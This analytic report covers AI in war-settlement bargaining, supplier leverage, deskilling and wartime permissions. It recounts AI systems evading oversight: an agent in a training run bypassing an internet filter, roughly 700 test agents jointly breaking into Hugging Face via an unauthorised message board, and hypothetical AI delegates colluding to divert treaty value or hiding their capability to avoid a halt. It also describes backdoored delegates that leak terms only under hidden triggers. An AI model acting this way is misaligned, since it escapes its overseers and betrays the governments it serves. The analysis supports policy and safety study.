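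*Freeing Thucydides* expects small agreements to accumulate, perhaps very fast, rather than a single grand bargain. Once everyone had acceptable terms, they would prefer to remove the threat of force permanently. One commenter welcomes this because deliberate agreements would replace evolutionary competition, which he thinks tends to produce bad futures. The author is more cautious, noting that if the people in power have bad goals, the settlement could lock those in.

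Parties that value flexibility could leave some subjects open or require regular reviews. A review would be safer than renegotiation is today, because neither side could threaten war while the enforcer held the weapons. But the side that gained most from the original terms would have to agree to the review in advance, and could insist on a veto. Governments that keep the right to withdraw from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction at short notice also seem unlikely to sign a settlement they can never leave, unless they are badly frightened.

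### Leaders against their own populations

The parties to a settlement are governments, or perhaps just the people who control them. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if the AIs are loyal to leaders instead of countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. An automated army would remove much of that dependence, and an enforcer that guaranteed each signatory's position would remove the rest. The Beagle Channel treaty became possible after Argentina's generals lost power. If a settlement in 1979 had also protected their rule, it might have prevented a war and kept them in office.

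In *AI 2027*, a fictional American AI project requires a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials to approve any change to the AI's governing document. All committee members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the system. These safeguards make it harder for one member to plot against the others, but they do not protect the public if the whole committee acts together.

Forethought recognises that confidential tools for coordination could help people plan coups. Another of its proposals might help citizens resist them. AI systems would compare a government's internal records with its public claims and report inconsistencies to an oversight body, without exposing the records. Forethought thinks AI can already do the core of this fairly reliably, though catching an institution that manipulates its own records would be much harder. A treaty could require this check, public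 terms and approval by each country's legislature before any military power is transferred to an enforcer. Those conditions would offer little protection in a state whose legislature already obeys its leader.

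## The risks of depending on AI for negotiation and settlement

A state can become dependent on AI long before it gives an AI enforcer control of its weapons. If its analysts, negotiators and commanders all work through a model that a foreign company runs, the company or the company's home government can threaten to switch the model off.

### What a supplier can charge

Suppose state A gets its military AI from a company in a third state, C, and losing it would cut A's chance of winning a war against B from 0.5 to 0.35. War would then be worth 25 to A and 55 to B, so the bargaining range would fall from 40–60 to 25–45. If A and B split the difference, A would get 35 instead of 50. C could therefore extract up to 15 points from A by threatening to cut off access, perhaps as a military base or a trade concession, and might never have to carry out the threat. B would gain the same 15 points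 from a cutoff, so C could also invite B to bid for one.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut a rival off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

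AI fits this account only partly. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a ministry can run a model on its own computers regardless of what others use. A ministry that rents its AI through the cloud, however, faces both effects. The supplier may be able to read its prompts, which in a negotiation could be more valuable than the power to cut it off. If B learned from C that A would accept 40, A could get up to 10 points less than under an equal split and might never find out why.

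### Interruptions so far

The best-known interruption involved email rather than AI. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes. Quell (2025), in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to Court staff, and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the Court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, but had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. Both accounts can be true, since Khan could lose his email while the Court kept its contract with Microsoft.

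It is still unclear who decided to disconnect Khan. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the Court had made the decision, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, as Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap* summarises. The answer may not matter much to a government worried about its own position, because the decision was a response to an American sanction either way, and an American supplier would have to respond to the next one too.

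Milward gave the MPs some reasons not to worry. He said technology was one of America's greatest exports, so Washington had little reason to cut off an ally. The committee's chair replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland. Milward also said that Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts, and that one of its products could run some kinds of work temporarily without a connection. More data centres in Britain would also help, but he said only 1,800 of the roughly 10,000 AI services on Microsoft's cloud were available from a model based there.

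A company can also withdraw service on its own initiative. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press allegations about an Israeli military unit. He wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. A state at war could therefore lose a service even if the supplier's government was on its side.

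The US Defense Department cut off Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, in a 2026 dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department wanted Anthropic to remove some restrictions on the use of its models, and the talks broke down, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time an American company had received that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). DW reported that defence contractors then had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their government work.

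The courts have not settled the dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A California judge temporarily blocked one version of the designation in March, and a Washington appeals court declined to block the other in April. In August a federal judge ruled against the department, but a senior official soon insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

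A supplier that forbids a particular use in effect withdraws part of the service. The United States had no replacement for Claude ready when the Iran war began, even though it could look for other suppliers at home. A foreign government would have less choice, and it could also lose a model because of a dispute between the supplier and the US government.

Safety problems can also interrupt a service. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced a pause in tool use by its most capable models, along with most of their training and testing, after an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access. Tools let a model search, run programs or act on other systems. It is unclear whether any customer lost service, and a responsible government would probably want a supplier to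 pause after such an incident. But a similar pause could stop an AI delegate in the middle of talks if it needed tools to read documents or send offers.

No government appears to have publicly reported losing access to an AI system during a negotiation. The cases are evidence that suppliers, their governments and safety incidents can each interrupt a service, but they are weaker evidence of how often any of them will.

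### Tampering that tests could miss

A supplier that can influence a state's AI has less need to switch it off. The supplier could train an AI delegate to reveal the minimum terms its government would accept, or to concede on issues the supplier cares about, but only under conditions that testers are unlikely to reproduce.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere built hidden behaviour of this kind into models, training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training the models on inputs that provoked it could teach them to hide it better. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, their results are not evidence that any commercial model has it. But a government that bought a model with hidden behaviour could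 not count on further training to make it safe.

A constant bias would be fairly easy to find. Suppose an AI delegate always settles for 2 points less than it should, and results normally vary with a standard deviation of 5. About 50 simulated negotiations would give a government an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But if the delegate gave way only when a particular minister's name appeared in the file, thousands of simulations without that name would not reveal the bias. Testers should therefore use real names and real maps, so they must protect the tests as carefully as the talks.

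A secret switch could also prevent a settlement. Suppose B has arranged for C to disable A's AI as soon as a war begins. A still thinks its chance of winning is 0.5 and demands at least 40. B knows that A's chance is 0.35 and will concede at most 45, so they can still agree. But if war cost each of them only 4, A would demand at least 46 and B would concede at most 39, and no settlement would satisfy both. B could not prove its advantage without exposing the switch, which A would then remove.

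Running a fixed copy of the model on A's own computers would stop the supplier from changing it after the tests or reading A's prompts, but it would not remove anything the supplier had already trained into the model. A second model from an unrelated company could check each proposed concession, although it would miss any fault the two models share.

### When everyone asks the same model

Suppose A, B and their mediator all use the same model, and it puts A's chance of winning at 0.65 when the true figure is 0.5. Both governments then think that the deals acceptable to both sides give A between 55 and 75, and they may settle on 65 without much argument. Separate errors can leave two states with no deal that both will accept, while a shared error can make agreement easier. But this agreement leaves B with 35, and B would have reason to break it once it found the error.

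Buying models from different companies may help less than a government hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company tended to err together, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were test questions with known answers, so the overlap could be larger or smaller when models estimate who would win a war.

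Using the same model might also make two governments more predictable to each other. The calmest game in Payne's simulated nuclear crises was GPT-5.2's game against itself. But Claude and Gemini escalated further when they played against themselves, and one game per model is very little evidence.

A mediator could at least use a different model family than the parties do. It would be safer still to get one estimate of the military odds from people who worked without AI and had not seen the model's answer. A foreign ministry can do this only if it still employs people who can make such estimates themselves.

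### Losing the skill to negotiate

Junior diplomats learn by drafting cables, sitting through long meetings and making mistakes in minor talks. This is also the work that AI does most cheaply. No one seems to have measured whether diplomats who use AI become worse at working without it.

The closest evidence on whether relying on AI weakens skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot precancerous growths. When doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 percent before the centres adopted it to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Diplomacy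 also requires a wider range of skills than spotting growths, and some, such as maintaining friendships with foreign officials, may not depend on AI at all.

A state that loses negotiating skill by relying on AI would give its supplier more leverage. Suppose a good AI delegate raises A's bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.65 and its settlement from 50 to 53 points. After ten years of leaving negotiation to the AI, A's own diplomats might manage a weight of only 0.35. If C then cut off the service, A's settlement would fall to 47, a loss of twice what A gained by adopting the AI.

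### Undue trust in machine advice

Officials who no longer practise may also find it harder to tell when the AI is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people accept a machine's advice on a military task. They recruited 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or entirely obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more. In most of these they answered, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

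People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. If the advice was wrong as often as it was right, it would have contradicted their first answer about half the time. They therefore probably followed the advice in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed with them.

How often people with an AI adviser changed their answers depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The last figure is the least certain because few participants were near the top of the scale. Describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

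Many officials who have used a chatbot for a year or two probably fall near the middle of that scale, where people deferred most. One suggested safeguard is for arbitrators to write down a provisional decision before seeing the model's. The experiment casts doubt on this, because participants also committed to an answer first and often abandoned it.

The participants were members of the public working under time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn argue that they represent the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft reasonably well. They are less representative of ambassadors who have weeks to read a draft. To test diplomats directly, a ministry could give them a treaty with a serious error and an AI summary that describes the treaty as sound, then count how many find the error.

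When people do have to decide in seconds, misplaced trust in automated systems can kill. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Failures in the automated tracking and identification systems contributed, as did an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

### Permissions in wartime

A government can limit the harm from bad advice by restricting what its AI may do without approval. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that war could weaken those limits. They hypothesize that conflict makes leaders feel more threatened and therefore value speed and scale more highly. Those leaders would then give AI systems access to more secrets, the power to issue commands, or permission to act without a human's approval.

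If an AI's aims differ from its government's, each permission it is given adds a danger. More information can help it understand its situation, and the power to issue commands lets it act on that understanding. If nobody has to approve its actions, warning signs may go unnoticed for longer.

A simple calculation shows why a sensible government might still take the risk. Suppose a serious AI failure would lose A 200 points. If letting the AI act alone is worth 2 points in peacetime, A should allow it only if the chance of failure is below 1 percent. If a war makes speed more valuable and raises that benefit to 15 points, A should accept a chance of up to 7.5 percent, even though the system is no safer, because A would give up more by refusing to use it.

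Kempkey and colleagues think the case is strongest in fragile states during long wars, when AI might fill administrative and intelligence jobs the government can no longer staff. The system may replace the people who would have supervised it. Outsiders might also have trouble seeing a failure inside a conflict zone, tracing it to the AI, or getting safe access to shut the system down.

They offer several reasons why this might not happen. Leaders at war may become more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a mistake could lose them the war. They could give an AI more information but still require human approval for every action. AI could also improve record keeping and reduce corruption, which would make a weak state easier to supervise. Finally, the hypothesis matters only if states in smaller wars can get highly capable AI.

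Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative part of their study. They say researchers still need to test whether conflict makes leaders feel more threatened, and whether feeling threatened leads them to give AI riskier permissions. An experiment could show officials the same AI system with the same failure rate, randomly vary how badly a war was going, and ask which permissions they would grant. Meanwhile, governments could make every wartime AI permission expire after a few weeks unless someone outside the military command renewed it.

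### An AI with aims of its own

The cases so far assume that the AI serves its government or its supplier. An AI delegate with its own aims would be a third party to the negotiation. Suppose the AI delegates of A and B both favour giving AI systems more computing power. They could draft a peace treaty that gives each state 42 and puts the remaining 16 into a joint data centre that neither government needs. Both governments would get more than the 40 they expect from war, so the treaty would pass a check against their minimum terms. Settling saves the 20 that war would destroy, and AI delegates with their own aims could take nearly all of it without giving either government a reason to fight.

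Present systems provide only partial evidence that AIs could cooperate in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kempkey and colleagues list the case among recent losses of control. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. The agents coordinated without orders, but for a narrow purpose connected with their task.

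Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war to a more extreme case, in which AI systems are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with humanity's. Goldstein argues that the standard obstacles to a deal would be unusually large.

Neither people nor AI systems could easily judge who would win a war between them. Scores on multiple-choice tests are little help in predicting the outcome of a war, and there would be no earlier wars between people and AI to study. People might also be too confident. If they assumed that AI systems would always be docile, they would put their chance of winning at 100 percent and see no reason to bargain.

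The parties would also find it harder to commit to a settlement, because AI keeps improving and because conceding some of the things in dispute would shift power. If people and AI systems bargained over an off-switch, for example, whichever side made a concession would be weaker in the next round, much as a state that gives up a strategic hill is easier to attack.

A limited war between humans and an AI might be hard to keep limited. States often stop at boundaries that both sides can recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on attacking cities. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would lack such boundaries. Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and possibly giving AI systems territory or a part in democratic politics. Territory might supply a boundary, but it would also give AI systems something to defend and make them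 harder to switch off.

His argument covers AI that is roughly as powerful as humans. A far stronger AI would lose very little by fighting, and people would have little to bargain with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines how people could lose their bargaining power without a war. Some economists and AI executives hope that people and AI will keep needing each other, so that both continue to gain from cooperation. Mohseni replies that bargaining protects a party only down to its disagreement point, which may be lower than what it had before the other party appeared. If A held all of the disputed 100 before B arrived, and its disagreement point is now 40, bargaining guarantees it only 40.

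In his model, people have two sources of leverage over an AI that does not care about them: the part of its output it would lose without their help, and the part they could destroy if cooperation ended. Together these must exceed the share of resources people need to stay as well off as they were before AI. Suppose they need 30 percent. If the AI would lose 40 percent of its output without them, a deal that meets this need is possible. If it would lose only 10 percent, they must also be able to destroy more than 20 percent. Even then, an AI with strong bargaining power might leave them with less than they need.

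The second kind of leverage shrinks as AI becomes more productive. Damage worth 30 is 30 percent of an output of 100 but only 3 percent of an output of 1,000.

People could halt AI development while they still have leverage, just as B could attack before A's new system was ready, but they would need to know when. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then under certain conditions every such AI would gain by hiding its ability, even one that cared about people. One condition is that the AI loses little by hiding its ability compared with what it expects to gain by continuing. A government that relied only on capability tests to decide when to stop might therefore stop too late.

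Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, people could keep their leverage. If an AI wanted only a limited amount, it would have less reason to take what people need. He points out that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. A state that rents AI from abroad then still has to bargain with its supplier.

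### What each remedy costs and leaves

| Remedy | Main cost | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| National model | Chips, data centres and researchers, usually for a weaker model | Foreign chip makers keep some leverage, and a domestic company may refuse some uses |
| Open-weight model on the state's own computers | Hardware and staff, and a lag behind the best closed models | The developer may have trained in hidden behaviour, and rivals can study the same model |
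| Several suppliers | Extra contracts and testing, and more companies that hold secrets | One government may control all the suppliers, and their models may share errors |
| Human teams kept in practice | Staff time and slower work | People cannot match AI where speed matters, as in planning air strikes |

A backup can reduce a supplier's leverage even if the state never uses it. Suppose A keeps an open-weight model ready that would give it a 0.46 chance of winning. If C cut off the better system, A's expected settlement would fall from 50 to 46, so C could extract only 4 points instead of 15. If A thinks there is a one in five chance that C will threaten to do this, the backup saves A 2.2 points on average, and A should be willing to pay up to that much for it. The backup has to be ready before the crisis, with staff who have used it and data in a format the model can read.

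Having several suppliers can work better still, if they really compete. Mohseni proves that when an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, no group can get more than the minimum it would accept. He sees this as a danger for people, but the same effect helps a government that buys AI. The effect disappears if the suppliers act together, and a US president can make American suppliers do so by ordering them all to stop serving a country. Three American suppliers would protect A against a company's change of policy or a safety pause, but not against American sanctions. One American supplier and a Chinese open-weight model would protect it better, but A would have to check a model from a country it may not trust.

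Building a national model is the most expensive way to reduce dependence and suits only a few states. Milward advised Britain to concentrate on using AI instead of copying costly models and infrastructure. Microsoft profits when governments take that advice, but the advice is probably right about the cost for most countries. A small state might do better to share the work of running and inspecting an open-weight model with neighbours it trusts.

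None of the three remedies that change the supplier would deal with an AI that had its own aims. But running the model at home lets the government cut the power, which preserves one of Mohseni's two kinds of leverage. Human teams also help by reducing what the state would lose if it switched the AI off. A ministry could measure that loss by running the same practice negotiation once a year with its AI and once without, then comparing the terms.
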